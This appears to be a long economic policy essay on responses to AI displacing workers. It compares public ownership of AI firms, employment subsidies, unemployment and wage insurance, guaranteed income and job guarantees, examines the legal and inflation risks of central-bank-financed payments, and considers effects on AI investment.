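Policies should be judged on more than the revenue they raise. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, a paper for the DeepMind Institute, part of Google's AI company, Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies. They consider welfare, feasibility, whether a policy gives people agency, and whether it would work across different scenarios for AI. A separate Google DeepMind research paper with the same title compares 24 measures and favors starting with a negative income tax, which gives people with low incomes a payment that shrinks as they earn more. The paper's ranking relies on an automated evaluation by several AI agents, so it is an informed judgment and not evidence of what the policies would do.

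Public ownership is stronger on agency and durability than on yield. A state can own a pool of investments through a sovereign wealth fund. Trammell and Ho (2026) explain in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that Alaska's fund pays residents a yearly dividend, while Norway's helps finance public services. Alaska's fund holds more than $100,000 per resident, but the 2025 dividend was $1,000, partly because the state also uses the fund's earnings for its budget. Paying every American $15,000 a year from a 4 percent return would take a fund of about $128 trillion, almost four times US GDP.

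If the government borrows to buy shares, it keeps only the difference between the return and the interest. If shares return 7 percent on average and the government pays 4 percent interest on its bonds, a $1 trillion fund would earn $30 billion a year, or $88 per resident, but could lose hundreds of billions in a crash. Bearer-Friend and Polcz, cited by Dynan and colleagues, propose instead that generative AI companies pay a one-time tax in their own shares. If those companies were worth $10 trillion and gave up a tenth of their shares, a 4 percent return would provide about $120 per resident each year. Legislators would have to decide which companies to tax, and investors who feared a second tax would be less willing to finance new companies.

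A fund limited to listed companies could miss much of the gain. Trammell and Patel, also cited by Dynan and colleagues, report that privately held firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. Investing early in private firms is complicated, and some would fail publicly. Politicians could also use the fund to favor particular companies.

Public ownership has two advantages over taxes. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but selling the public's shares would meet more resistance. Companies would also find it harder to avoid paying the public as a shareholder than to avoid paying tax, because they reduce their tax bills to leave more for shareholders.

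Trammell and Ho also discuss the worry that people who live on government payments would have little power once nobody needs their work. A wealth fund gives the state votes in companies, while distributing shares to individuals gives citizens those votes directly. Trammell and Ho don't consider the worry decisive, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labor the market values little.

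Individual accounts have to start early. Anthropic wants to expand the new federal accounts for newborns to cover all working-age adults, and to fund them partly with shares in AI companies. But $1,000 invested at birth grows to only about $4,300 in 30 years at a real return of 5 percent. To pay out $15,000 a year at a 4 percent return, an account would need $375,000, and reaching that amount over the same 30 years would require a first deposit of almost $87,000. Anthropic accepts that the accounts couldn't make up for permanent job losses that happen soon.

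Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues also want households to own more capital, especially those with low incomes and self-employed people who lack social insurance. In places where households already save a lot, the researchers would let people withdraw perhaps a third of their savings early if the government declares a period of prolonged unemployment. This would help people through a temporary shock. But encouraging workers to save more of their wages would reduce spending in the meantime, which is a drawback if demand is already weak. Taxing the rich to pay for deposits into households' accounts would avoid this problem.

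Shares also offer some insurance against displacement, because they should do well if AI raises profits at workers' expense. But today's prices already reflect the profits investors expect, so someone who buys now gains extra only if AI turns out to be more profitable than they expect.

Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could begin with modest purchases, or pass a law that starts them automatically if capital's share of income rises above a set level. If Congress waits for proof, the owners who gain most might be able to block the policy. The measure of capital's share should exclude depreciation. Otherwise, a boom in short-lived chips could trigger purchases even if owners were no richer.

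### Countries that use AI but own little of it

Suppose a British law firm spends $100,000 a year to employ a paralegal. Taxes are about a third of the cost of employing someone in rich countries, so the state receives about $33,000. The firm then replaces her with a $60,000 subscription to American software. Its profit rises by $40,000, on which Britain collects 25 percent, or $10,000. The other $60,000 leaves the country as a deductible expense. Britain loses about $23,000 a year in revenue and may also have to support the paralegal.

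Wossnig finds that the usual taxes mostly miss this money. A higher corporate tax would reach only the firm's $40,000, and a tax on computing would reach only servers in Britain. A digital services tax, which a foreign company owes on its sales to local customers, would reach the $60,000. A withholding tax, which the customer deducts before paying the supplier, would also reach it.

Digital services taxes and withholding taxes are both hard to use. Britain's digital services tax is 2 percent, so it would collect $1,200 on $60,000 of AI subscriptions if it covered them. A 20 percent withholding tax would collect $12,000, but the tax treaty between Britain and the United States rules it out for most license fees. The supplier might raise its price in response to either tax. Other governments may also retaliate, and Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 under American pressure.

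Foreign ownership also worsens the European results. If foreigners supply all the new capital in Bastani and colleagues' model, the deficit rises even when governments don't expand public services. The owners spend their income abroad, so it escapes the consumption tax, and it can also escape the capital tax if countries tax people where they live.

Small countries have less power to respond. Greenberg Gelbwaser and colleagues point out that exporters and wealthy residents can move profits or themselves to low-tax countries, and that small countries usually pay more to borrow. The global minimum tax on large companies is meant to limit such moves, but it depends on enforcement and on cooperation between rival powers. The United States has more leverage because it has a large market and many of the leading AI companies are based there.

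A country that imports AI could instead buy shares in the foreign companies that supply it. Trammell and Ho note that shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company does business or moves its headquarters. Norway's fund already invests abroad, but Norway paid for it with oil revenue. A country without such income would have to buy the shares at market prices, using money from taxes or loans that it also needs for its displaced workers.

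## Should the money go to everyone, or to people who work?

While most adults can still find work, a government can usually support demand at lower cost and with less inflation by helping people who lose pay, or by making workers cheaper to employ, than by paying everyone. But benefits tied to a past or present job miss many people, and wage subsidies reach fewer people if AI leaves few jobs.

The table compares five ways to spend $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of US GDP. When people take a new job at lower pay, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. An employment subsidy pays firms part of their wage bill, and a cut in payroll taxes has much the same effect.

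| | What $1 trillion a year buys | Demand | Prices and hiring | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal payment | $3,000 for every resident | Some goes to people who save it | Doesn't lower firms' costs; some people work less | Nobody, but displaced workers get little |
| Unemployment insurance | $30,000 each for 33 million people | Replaces lost spending | Doesn't lower firms' costs; some people search longer | People who never had a job or whose benefits have run out |
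| Wage insurance | $15,000 each for 67 million people | Replaces part of lost spending | Encourages people to accept lower-paid jobs | People who find no job |
| Employment subsidy | 5 or 6 percent of all wages and benefits | Raises workers' income | Lowers firms' costs, so they hire more and charge less | People without a job |
| Guaranteed public jobs | 14 million jobs at $70,000 each, including $52,000 in pay | Most goes to people with few savings | Hires people directly; raises costs for low-wage employers | People who can't work |

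Paying only displaced workers costs much less than paying everyone the same amount. If AI displaced 10 million workers, paying each of them $30,000 a year would cost $300 billion. The same $300 billion divided among all residents would give each person less than $900 a year.

### The case for employment subsidies

Fornaro and Wolf recommend that the government pay firms a fraction s of their wage bill and tax capitalists to fund it. With s at 5 percent, a worker who earns $1,000 a week costs the firm $950. Firms still spend a fraction 1 − J of their revenue on labor, but workers receive more than firms spend:

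workers' share of output = (1 − J) ÷ (1 − s)

When automation cuts labor's share of costs from 60 to 57 percent, a 5 percent subsidy brings workers' share of output back to 60 percent. The subsidy costs 3 percent of output and prevents the slump, just as a cash transfer of the same size from owners to workers would.

The subsidy has an advantage over cash because it holds down prices. In the earlier example, automation at full employment raises the price level from 100 to 104.6. With a 5 percent subsidy, the price level would be 99.4, and the real wage would be 100.6 instead of 95.6. The central bank could then maintain full employment without accepting extra inflation.

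A constant 5 percent subsidy lowers the price level once rather than reducing inflation every year, and withdrawing it would push prices up again. The result also assumes that competition forces firms to pass on the saving.

Congress could deliver the subsidy by cutting the 7.65 percent payroll tax that US employers pay on most wages. It would have to replace the revenue, which funds Social Security and Medicare, with taxes on capital. The cut would also apply to jobs that were never at risk. In the slump, a subsidy that prevented a 12 percent fall in employment would save about 19 million jobs, at roughly $50,000 a job. With unemployment at 4 percent, the subsidy could create few extra jobs, and each would cost many times as much.

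**The effect on automation.** Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is too small to change which tasks firms automate. The condition is

cost of AI for a task < (1 − s) × cost of a worker for the same task

In their example, AI makes a newly automated task 23 percent cheaper. If wages didn't change, a 5 percent subsidy would still leave AI much cheaper than the worker, but a 25 percent subsidy would make the worker cheaper. Firms would put people back on tasks that machines do at lower cost, and the economy would lose the productivity gain. In practice, AI's advantage varies from task to task, so even a small subsidy would preserve some jobs that AI could do slightly more cheaply. The economy loses little in those cases, because automating those jobs would have saved little.

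**The effect on investment.** When demand is weak, the subsidy encourages investment, because firms expect to sell more. At full employment it does the opposite. Workers consume more, the central bank has to raise interest rates to prevent overheating, and firms build less capital. Fornaro and Wolf therefore want the subsidy carefully calibrated. They don't report long-run figures for different rates, but their equations imply the following if the central bank maintains full employment:

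| Permanent subsidy | Return on capital | Output | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 110 | 63 |
| 1% | 5.1% | 108 | 62 |
| 5% | 6.8% | 102 | 61 |

A 5 percent subsidy that continued after the economy had recovered would eventually leave workers slightly worse off than no subsidy, because they would receive a larger share of a smaller output. A permanent cash transfer from owners to workers would have the same drawback.

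A small subsidy is valuable when the central bank can't cut rates far enough. In Fornaro and Wolf's lower-bound simulation, where the natural rate falls to −0.4 percent, workers' income ends at about 58. Since each percentage point of subsidy raises the natural rate by roughly 0.4 points, a subsidy of about 1 percent should restore full employment. These numbers depend on a model in which investment responds very strongly to interest rates, but they suggest the subsidy should shrink as employment recovers.

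### Replacing lost pay

Unemployment insurance goes to people who have just lost their wages, so it restores spending where it has fallen. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* defends it because nobody knows whom AI will displace. A decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that people should stop training as radiologists, but radiology jobs are now more popular than ever. A wage or training subsidy for radiologists would have been wasted. Unemployment insurance exists in every US state and pays people in any occupation, though it struggled with the volume of claims during the pandemic and still has gaps.

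Senate Democrats led by Ron Wyden introduced a bill in October 2026 to fill some of those gaps. The bill would set federal minimum standards, cover more kinds of workers, and pay benefits for 52 weeks instead of the usual 26 when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*).

That trigger could fail in the kind of displacement the bill is meant for. In the most severe scenario that Dynan and colleagues examine, the economy has 6 percent fewer workers, which would be almost 10 million people in the United States today. But most of them leave the labor force, so the unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points. From its current level, it would reach about 6 percent, well short of 8.5 percent. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better trigger, because it falls when people lose their jobs,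 whether or not they keep looking for work.

Longer benefits also give people a reason to delay taking a job, since the payments stop when they start work. This matters less when jobs are scarce, because a job one person turns down goes to someone else.

Wage insurance avoids the problem by paying people only after they return to work. If a paralegal who earned $80,000 can now find only a $50,000 job, insurance that covers half the loss would pay her $15,000 a year. The United States ran a small program like this for workers displaced by foreign trade. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) reports estimates that the program raised the probability of employment by 8 to 17 percent and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower benefit spending. These results are encouraging, but they come from an economy that still had plenty of jobs.

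AI Frontiers also praises Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, under which firms cut hours instead of dismissing staff and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Germany was the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. The program suits a temporary fall in sales, after which firms want the same workers back, but it only postpones layoffs if AI has taken over the work.

### Do universal payments make people work less?

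The best American evidence comes from a trial in which two nonprofits gave 1,000 people $1,000 a month for three years. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compares them with 2,000 people who were randomly assigned to receive $50 a month instead. Participants were between 21 and 40 and had an average household income of about $29,900, so the larger payments raised it by about 40 percent.

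Recipients worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group, and their labor market participation rate was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their own income, not counting the payments, was about $1,800 a year lower. Their partners cut back by a similar amount. For each dollar a household received, it earned 29 cents less, so its total income rose by 71 cents. Recipients used most of the extra time for leisure and didn't find better jobs.

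According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the reduction was concentrated among people under 30, who were about 4 percentage points less likely to be employed, while those over 30 showed no statistically significant change. The comparison by age was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

Smaller payments have had less effect. Vivalt and colleagues cite a program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, that paid $400 a month for nine months and another that pays low-income mothers $333 a month. Neither significantly changed employment. Alaska's yearly dividend, which was $1,606 in 2019, goes to almost every resident and has no end date. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states and found no effect on total employment, although part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

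When a whole state receives money, as in Alaska, people spend it at local businesses, which then hire. Jones and Marinescu think this may have offset any reduction in Alaskans' willingness to work. The trial couldn't show this effect because it had too few recipients to affect the local economy. But Alaska's dividend is only about a tenth of a $15,000 payment.

We can't reliably predict from any of this evidence what a large permanent payment would do. The reduction in work grew over the three years of the trial, which suggests a longer program would have a larger effect. People who know the money will stop also have a reason to keep their jobs, though some may take time off while they can afford to. Donors funded the trial, but a national program would need higher taxes, which would reduce what people gain from working.

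The effect of people working less depends on the state of the economy. At full employment, if everyone worked 5 percent less, about the reduction in the trial, output would fall by roughly 3 percent while the payments kept demand high, so prices would rise. In a slump, other people would take most of the hours recipients gave up, and output would hardly change.

### Guaranteed jobs

In September 2026, Congresswoman Ayanna Pressley reintroduced a resolution calling for a legal right to a job. Her office's *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026) describes public jobs in child care, elder care, transit and environmental protection, which the federal government would fund and local communities would run. The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee*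 (2026).

Such a program would stabilize demand automatically, because it would hire people as private firms dismissed them and shrink as firms hired again. It would also reach new graduates who don't qualify for unemployment insurance. Jobs in care would increase the supply of a service that AI may not make cheaper.

The main economic difficulty with the guarantee is its $25 wage. Tens of millions of Americans earn less than that an hour, and many would apply. Pressley's office counts this as an advantage, because low-wage employers would have to offer more. But those employers would also raise prices, whereas an employment subsidy lowers them. Early in automation, when full employment requires lower real wages, a $25 guarantee would put more people on the public payroll and fewer in private jobs. A lower guaranteed wage would reduce this problem but provide less income.

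Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants full employment to be the goal of AI policy. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, makes four objections to universal payments, whether they come as cash or as shares:

- They undervalue the dignity, purpose and social contact that people get from work.
- They neglect full employment, which gives workers the bargaining power to win higher wages.
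- They use up money that could create jobs.
- They miss the chance to create good jobs in care and other neglected services.

Sperling's example is the New Deal. In 1933, when unemployment was 24.9 percent, President Franklin Roosevelt's aides told him that sending checks would cost much less than public work programs, but he chose the programs. Young men who joined one of them, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. This is evidence that public jobs can have lasting benefits, but it doesn't show that they did more good than an equal amount of cash would have.

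The objection about money is strong because a trillion dollars can provide either $3,000 for everyone or about 14 million jobs. The objection about dignity is harder to test. In the Vivalt trial, well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the level of the comparison group. But most people in such a trial can still work if they want to, so the trial is weak evidence about people who can't find a job.

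Sperling also wants unpaid care and public service to count as work that deserves tax relief or pay. A job guarantee becomes more like a universal payment as more activities count as work.

**What people prefer.** In most surveys, more people prefer guaranteed jobs than guaranteed income. Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* describes a survey in which Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans to imagine that robots and AI did almost all paid work. More chose a jobs guarantee than a universal basic income, although consistent Democratic voters leaned toward the basic income. In a separate survey of more than 1,000 people from 60 countries, 52 percent preferred guaranteed jobs and 39 percent guaranteed income, according to TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026).

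These answers show that a job guarantee could win support, but the questions as reported didn't ask people to weigh costs. The wording of the options also matters. When Blue Rose asked how to deal with unemployment caused by AI, 54 percent chose "creating good-paying jobs" and only 17 percent "direct income support". Few people would object to a good-paying job, and the question doesn't address whether a government could create enough of them.

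### Are existing programs enough?

The policy writer Matt Bruenig takes that last poll as a sign that Americans are looking for new solutions they don't need. He argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* (2026) that ordinary social democratic policies would work: generous unemployment benefits, child allowances, and health care and education that don't depend on having a job. Governments would pay for them with taxes and could also own more capital. Americans already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year, and AI would add to a problem that welfare states can handle.

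Bruenig is right that no new kind of program is necessary. Less than half of the US population has a job at any time, and the rest live on pensions, public benefits and other people's wages. But the 60 million figure mostly reflects people who soon find other work, and supporting someone for three months costs far less than doing so for 20 years. The United States also has no nationwide cash benefit for a healthy adult without children whose unemployment insurance has run out. Bruenig's plan would require a large expansion of American programs, but much less change in countries such as Denmark.

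Supporters of universal payments want to cover that gap without deciding who deserves help. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both favor some version of the idea. Alex Bores, a New York politician quoted by Semafor, proposes an "AI Dividend" that would start automatically when economic measures passed set thresholds. This would avoid the cost of paying everyone while most people still have wages, but it depends on choosing thresholds that show when workers are being displaced.

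### If little work is left

Employment subsidies become much more expensive as AI takes over more tasks. The formula for workers' share of output gives the subsidy needed to keep that share at 60 percent, assuming firms don't reverse any automation:

| Labor's share of firms' costs | Subsidy needed | Cost as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 5% | 3% |
| 40% | 33% | 20% |
| 20% | 67% | 40% |
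| 5% | 92% | 55% |

In the last row, the state pays 92 cents of every dollar of wages. The money goes only to people who still have jobs, and those with the highest wages get the most. Firms also have a strong reason to hire people for tasks that machines do better. Wage insurance fails in the same circumstances, because there is no wage from a new job to top up.

Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute, also quoted by Semafor, doubts that this case will arise. He argues that people will move to other work as machines take over some tasks, because of comparative advantage, the principle that people can still be worth employing even if machines are better at everything, as long as machines are scarce and are needed for more valuable work. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on. If computing power becomes cheap enough, the most a firm would pay a person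 could fall below the cost of food and rent.

Public jobs could continue where people prefer a human, such as elder care or teaching. South Korea's program for older workers, which AI Frontiers mentions, employed about 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. In other fields, a guaranteed job would increasingly be a cash payment with an attendance requirement. Some people might still want the routine and company, but the state would be paying for supervisors and buildings as well as income.

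A universal payment would reach everyone in such an economy. The main economic objection to it is that it discourages work, but The Argument's *We may miss the sweatshops* points out that governments have less reason to worry about this when human labor is less valuable.

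## Who could create the money, and who could stop?

In the United States, no single institution can pay out helicopter money. Congress can send money to households but has left the creation of reserves to the Federal Reserve, which can't give them away. This division of powers makes a money-financed payment hard to start, but it may not be enough to stop one once millions of households depend on it.

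### What the law allows

**United States.** The Federal Reserve Act lets the Fed lend money and buy assets, so the Fed gets something in return for the money it creates. A check to every household would be a gift, which is neither a loan nor a purchase. *The Scope of Monetary Policy Actions Authorized under the Federal Reserve Act* (Small and Clouse, 2004) lists what the Fed may buy, including federal debt, gold, foreign currency, some commercial bills, and state and local debt due within six months. Small and Clouse found no express power to buy shares or corporate bonds. The Fed also has "incidental powers", but only those it needs to do its banking business within the limits of the Act.

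Emergency powers don't change this. Under Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, five members of the Fed's Board can authorize loans to borrowers other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". Since 2010, these loans have had to go through programs that are open to many borrowers and provide liquidity to the financial system, according to a federal rule on GovInfo. Congress can change these limits, and it suspended several of them in 2020, as Menand (2021) explains in *The Federal Reserve and the Crisis of 2020*.

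Under the Federal Reserve's *Section 14. Open-Market Operations*, the Fed may buy US government debt "only in the open market", so it has to buy from investors. The law once also allowed it to buy directly from the Treasury, but Congress removed that permission in 1979, according to notes to the US Code on GovInfo.

The open-market rule limits money creation less than it seems. The Treasury can sell a bond to a dealer, and the Fed can buy it from the dealer a few days later. The Fed bought bonds this way on a large scale during the pandemic. But it chose the amount itself, and the Treasury first had to find investors willing to buy.

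Congress and the Fed could come very close to helicopter money under existing law. Congress would vote for the payments, the Treasury would borrow, and the Fed would buy the bonds and replace them as they matured. The Fed couldn't legally bind itself to hold the bonds permanently, because its officials could always decide later to sell them.

**Euro area.** Article 123 of the EU treaty bars the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks from giving governments overdrafts or any other credit, and from buying debt directly from them. The article (EUR-Lex, *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union*, 2016) doesn't mention buying government debt from investors, but European and German courts have put conditions on that too, as *Interest rates not the money supply* (Orphal et al., 2022) describes.

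Article 123 doesn't mention households either. The fund manager Eric Lonergan has proposed that the ECB lend to commercial banks forever at zero interest, so that they can make loans on the same terms to every adult. *Dealing with the next downturn* (Bartsch, Boivin and colleagues, 2019) lists this as an option that would need a two-thirds majority on the ECB's Governing Council. Opponents would surely ask the courts to decide whether money that nobody has to repay counts as a loan. Changing Article 123 itself would require the agreement of all 27 member states.

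**Britain.** The government has an overdraft at the Bank of England, called the Ways and Means facility, which dates back to the Bank's founding loan of £1.2 million in 1694. Governments stopped using it as a main source of funds in the early 20th century. Borrowing this way had put so much cash into money markets that the Bank was losing control of short-term interest rates, according to OMFIF's *Ways and Means is not monetary financing… yet* (2020).

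In April 2020 the Treasury and the Bank extended the overdraft from its limit of £400 million to, in effect, as much as the government needed, The Independent reported. The Bank of England (2020) said that the government would repay any borrowing on the overdraft before the end of the year and would fund its pandemic spending by selling bonds. The Bank's *Consolidated balance sheet 31 March 2021* shows the overdraft at £370 million, close to its usual level. On the same date the Bank was lending £794 billion, more than 2,000 times as much, to its own fund for buying bonds from investors. The government hardly needed an overdraft when the fund was buying bonds on that scale.

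Some proposals would have central banks pay households in a digital currency that people hold directly with the central bank. Richter's *What's Behind the Fed's Project to Send Free Money to People Directly?* describes bills introduced in both houses of Congress in March 2020 that would have authorized the Fed to make such payments. A digital dollar could reach people without bank accounts, but the Fed would still need a new law to give money away.

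That channel now looks closed in the United States. A four-year ban on a central bank digital currency was due to take effect on July 11 as part of a housing law, according to PYMNTS's *US CBDC Ban Set to Become Law at Midnight* (2026). The ban matters little for household payments, since the government made three rounds of them in 2020 and 2021 without a digital currency.

### Two ways to leave the central bank in control

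Bernanke set out his design in 2016, in Brookings' *What tools does the Fed have left?*. Congress would create a special Treasury account at the Fed, which only the Fed's interest-rate committee could fill, perhaps up to a fixed limit. The committee would add money only when it judged that it couldn't otherwise meet its goals for employment and inflation. Congress and the president could then spend the money on tax rebates or public works, or leave it unspent. If they hadn't spent it by a deadline, the Fed could take it back.

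Bernanke separates the two decisions because he thinks payments to households are in effect tax rebates, which elected legislators should approve. The legal historian Christine Desan would probably ask why legislators shouldn't also control the amount. Desan (2026) argues that elected bodies have repeatedly claimed authority over money creation, including during the New Deal, to act for the people who elected them.

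Bartsch and her co-authors, who all worked for the investment company BlackRock, proposed a "standing emergency fiscal facility" in 2019, when interest rates were near or below zero in much of the rich world. The central bank would open the facility when it couldn't cut rates any further and expected inflation to stay well below target. While the facility was open, the treasury would spend the money and the central bank would keep bond yields at zero. The facility would close once the central bank had room to cut rates again and prices had caught up to where they would have been if inflation had stayed on target.

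This condition could keep the facility open for a long time. If inflation has been 1 percent for five years and the target is 2 percent, prices are about 5 percent below where they would be had the target been met. At 3 percent inflation, prices would take another five years to catch up.

Bartsch and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the exit before a crisis, partly because people who expect the facility to work will cut their spending less. In 2020, governments combined monetary and fiscal policy without such an agreement. Within about three months, Bartsch, Boivin and colleagues warned in *Policy revolution* that the new policy was "a slippery slope" without guardrails and a clear exit.

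Neither design was meant for a permanent loss of wages. The table shows how each would probably work in different conditions.

| Condition of the economy | Bernanke's account | BlackRock's facility |
|---|---|---|
| Deep recession, interest rates at zero, inflation too low | The Fed fills it and Congress decides how to spend the money | Opens, then closes after the recovery |
| Lasting displacement, weak demand, interest rates above zero | Probably stays empty while the Fed can still cut rates | Stays closed |
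| Lasting displacement, weak demand, interest rates at zero | The Fed may refill it many times, and Congress has to act each time | Opens, then closes once prices and interest rates recover |
| Lasting displacement, inflation above target | Stays empty | Stays closed |

In late 2026, the United States has inflation above target and an interest rate near 4 percent, so both would pay nothing, no matter how many people AI displaced.

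BlackRock's facility could restore demand at the lower bound and still leave displaced workers without support. Suppose AI permanently lowers the natural rate to −0.4 percent, as in one of Fornaro and Wolf's simulations, and inflation has dropped to zero. The central bank can't get the real interest rate below zero, so demand falls short and the facility opens. Once inflation is back at 2 percent, a policy rate of 1.6 percent gives the real rate that full employment requires. The facility can then close, but that ends the payments to a paralegal who now earns much less than before. If the natural rate were below −2 percent, demand would fall short again each time the facility closed.

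Bernanke's account is more flexible because the Fed would use its judgment, but that also makes it unpredictable. Sumner complains in TheMoneyIllusion's *Bernanke on helicopter money* that the trigger is vague. Bernanke considered helicopter money extremely unlikely even though most economists expected interest rates to reach zero in the next recession, so zero rates alone can't be the trigger. Bernanke also warns at Brookings that the program could do harm if the economy's problem isn't weak demand. Households couldn't plan around payments that depend on a committee's forecast and then a vote in Congress.

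### How a central bank loses control

Congress could respond by making the payment permanent and expecting the Fed to finance it. This could lead to fiscal dominance, in which the government's need for money decides monetary policy. Take a payment of $1,000 a month to every American adult, financed entirely with new reserves that pay interest:

1. **Households come to depend on it.** A couple receives $24,000 a year. They sign a lease they couldn't otherwise afford, or one of them stops looking for work.
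2. **Inflation rises.** After three years the payments have added almost $10 trillion to reserves. Spending has outgrown production, and inflation reaches 6 percent.
3. **The Fed raises its interest rate from 2 to 7 percent.** The added reserves now cost almost $500 billion a year more in interest. The Treasury also pays more on its ordinary debt, which is about as large as GDP, as old bonds mature and it has to replace them.
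4. **The government has to find the money.** It could cut the payment by about $150 a month, which would cover only the extra interest on the reserves, or it could raise taxes. Both would be unpopular, so it presses the Fed to lower rates instead.
5. **The Fed gives way or holds out.** If it lowers rates, inflation continues. If it keeps them high and the government changes nothing, the state's interest bill keeps growing.

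In 1981 the economists Thomas Sargent and Neil Wallace showed how a central bank can fail to control inflation by refusing to create money to cover government deficits. If the government never raises taxes or cuts spending, its debt grows until investors won't buy any more of it. The central bank then has to create the money, and inflation ends up higher than if it had done so at the start. People who expect this raise their prices and wage demands early, which makes the Fed's task even harder.

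An independent central bank can refuse from the start to finance the payment. The Treasury would then have to sell bonds to the public, and rising yields would press Congress to act. The outcome depends on which institution gives in first. Bernanke's account would leave the Fed especially exposed, because unelected officials would in effect be canceling a payment that most voters received.

The United States has escaped fiscal dominance once. The Fed held down the government's borrowing costs during the Second World War and kept doing so afterwards, even as inflation approached 20 percent in 1947. It regained control of interest rates only in 1951, through an agreement with the Treasury. By then war spending had fallen sharply and the budget was in surplus, so the government could manage without the Fed's help. A permanent payment to households wouldn't shrink on its own as war spending did.

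### Japan under Takahashi

Japan in the 1930s shows how well monetary finance can work and how hard it can be to stop. Takahashi Korekiyo became finance minister again in December 1931, during the Great Depression. He immediately took Japan off the gold standard, and the yen lost more than half its value against the dollar within a year, which helped exporters. Central government spending rose by about half in two years. From November 1932, the Bank of Japan bought new bonds directly from the government.

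Japan recovered earlier than most countries. Output grew by roughly 6 percent a year between 1932 and 1936, while consumer prices rose by only about 2 percent a year. The weaker yen and lower interest rates contributed to the recovery, along with monetary finance.

Under Takahashi's policy, the Bank of Japan also withdrew much of the money it had created, by reselling most of the bonds to commercial banks. This worked while the banks had few good borrowers. By 1935 firms wanted loans again, banks bought fewer bonds, and Takahashi decided that the government had to borrow less.

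The army and navy opposed Takahashi. Their share of the central government's budget had grown from about 31 percent in 1931 to almost half. He resisted their demands for more money in the 1936 budget, and on February 26, 1936, rebel army officers murdered him. His successor let military spending rise. Wholesale prices went up by about a fifth in 1937, the year full-scale war with China began, and the Bank of Japan went on to finance the war. By 1949 wholesale prices were about 200 times their level in the mid-1930s, though bombing and defeat had also destroyed much of the economy's capacity to produce goods.

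This episode is weak evidence that payments to households would end in runaway inflation. Pensioners and laid-off workers don't threaten ministers' lives as the army did, and a government that had lost control of its army might have paid for the war some other way. But the episode shows that a finance minister can recognize when to stop and still fail because the recipients have become too powerful. It also shows that a central bank needs willing buyers for its bonds when it wants to withdraw money. A central bank that had simply credited the treasury's account would have no bonds to sell. In 1947, Japan banned its central bank from buying new bonds directly from the government, except where parliament approves.

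### Could rules bind both institutions?

Supporters of money-financed payments can reply that the danger comes from waiting until inflation has arrived to decide whether to stop. A law could instead set the conditions in advance. It could let the central bank finance part of the payment only while its interest rate was at zero and inflation was below target, and automatically raise taxes to replace the new money when either condition ended.

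Suppose payments to displaced workers cost $1 trillion a year and new money covers half of that in a slump. When inflation returns to target, a surtax has to replace that $500 billion a year, or about 1.5 percent of GDP. This would add about 6 percentage points to the tax on all capital income. Households would keep their payments, so the Fed wouldn't have to fight them. Three years of slump would also leave $1.5 trillion of extra reserves. At an interest rate of 4 percent, those reserves would cost $60 billion a year, which the surtax would also have to cover.

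Congress could still repeal the rule, and its record with automatic measures is mixed. A 1997 law cut Medicare's fees to doctors whenever spending on their services grew too fast. Congress voted 17 times to postpone or soften the cuts, then abolished the formula in 2015. But it let the monthly child payments of 2021 expire after six months, even though most families with children received them. A surtax on capital would have fewer opponents than a cut in everyone's payment, but those opponents would have more money and better lobbyists.

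European law is harder to escape, because no single country can change Article 123 and courts enforce it. It is also the hardest to use in an emergency. An American rule would be easier to adopt and to abandon.

The simplest way to avoid the exit problem is to fund permanent payments with taxes from the start and temporary ones with borrowing. While interest rates are at zero, short-term borrowing costs the government no more than new money does. The central bank can still buy some of the bonds if it thinks demand is too weak, and it can later sell them without asking Congress to cut anyone's income.

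## What do these choices mean for the pace of AI?

Interest rates and automation taxes of the size economists recommend would probably have little direct effect on how fast companies develop and adopt AI. A company that expects enormous profits won't cancel a data center because its loan costs one percentage point more. Politics could have a larger effect, because voters who fear losing their income can block data centers or demand limits on AI.

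### Interest rates and data centers

Payments to households can speed up or slow down investment in AI, depending on whether the economy has idle workers. In a slump, payments raise sales, and firms that expect to sell more buy more equipment. In the slump that Fornaro and Wolf model, firms own no more capital than they did before AI advanced. If output had stayed at 100, they would have wanted about 7.5 percent more capital.

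How the government pays for the transfer also affects how much firms invest. If it borrows the money, firms have good reason to buy the extra equipment. If it taxes capital income, firms sell more but keep less of what each machine earns, and in this model the two effects cancel.

At full employment, payments push spending above what the economy can produce, so the central bank raises interest rates. Fornaro and Wolf's equations imply that a permanent employment subsidy or cash transfer costing 3 percent of output would eventually leave the economy with about a sixth less capital.

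The amount of AI hardware would shrink by less than that, because interest is a small part of the cost of owning it. Suppose the interest rate is 6 percent. A house that loses 2 percent of its value a year costs its owner 8 percent of its price annually, while a chip that loses a third of its value a year costs 39 percent. If the interest rate rises by one point, the cost of owning the house rises by 12.5 percent and the cost of owning the chip by less than 3 percent. Power plants and transmission lines last for decades, as houses do, so high rates might slow AI mainly by holding back its electricity supply.

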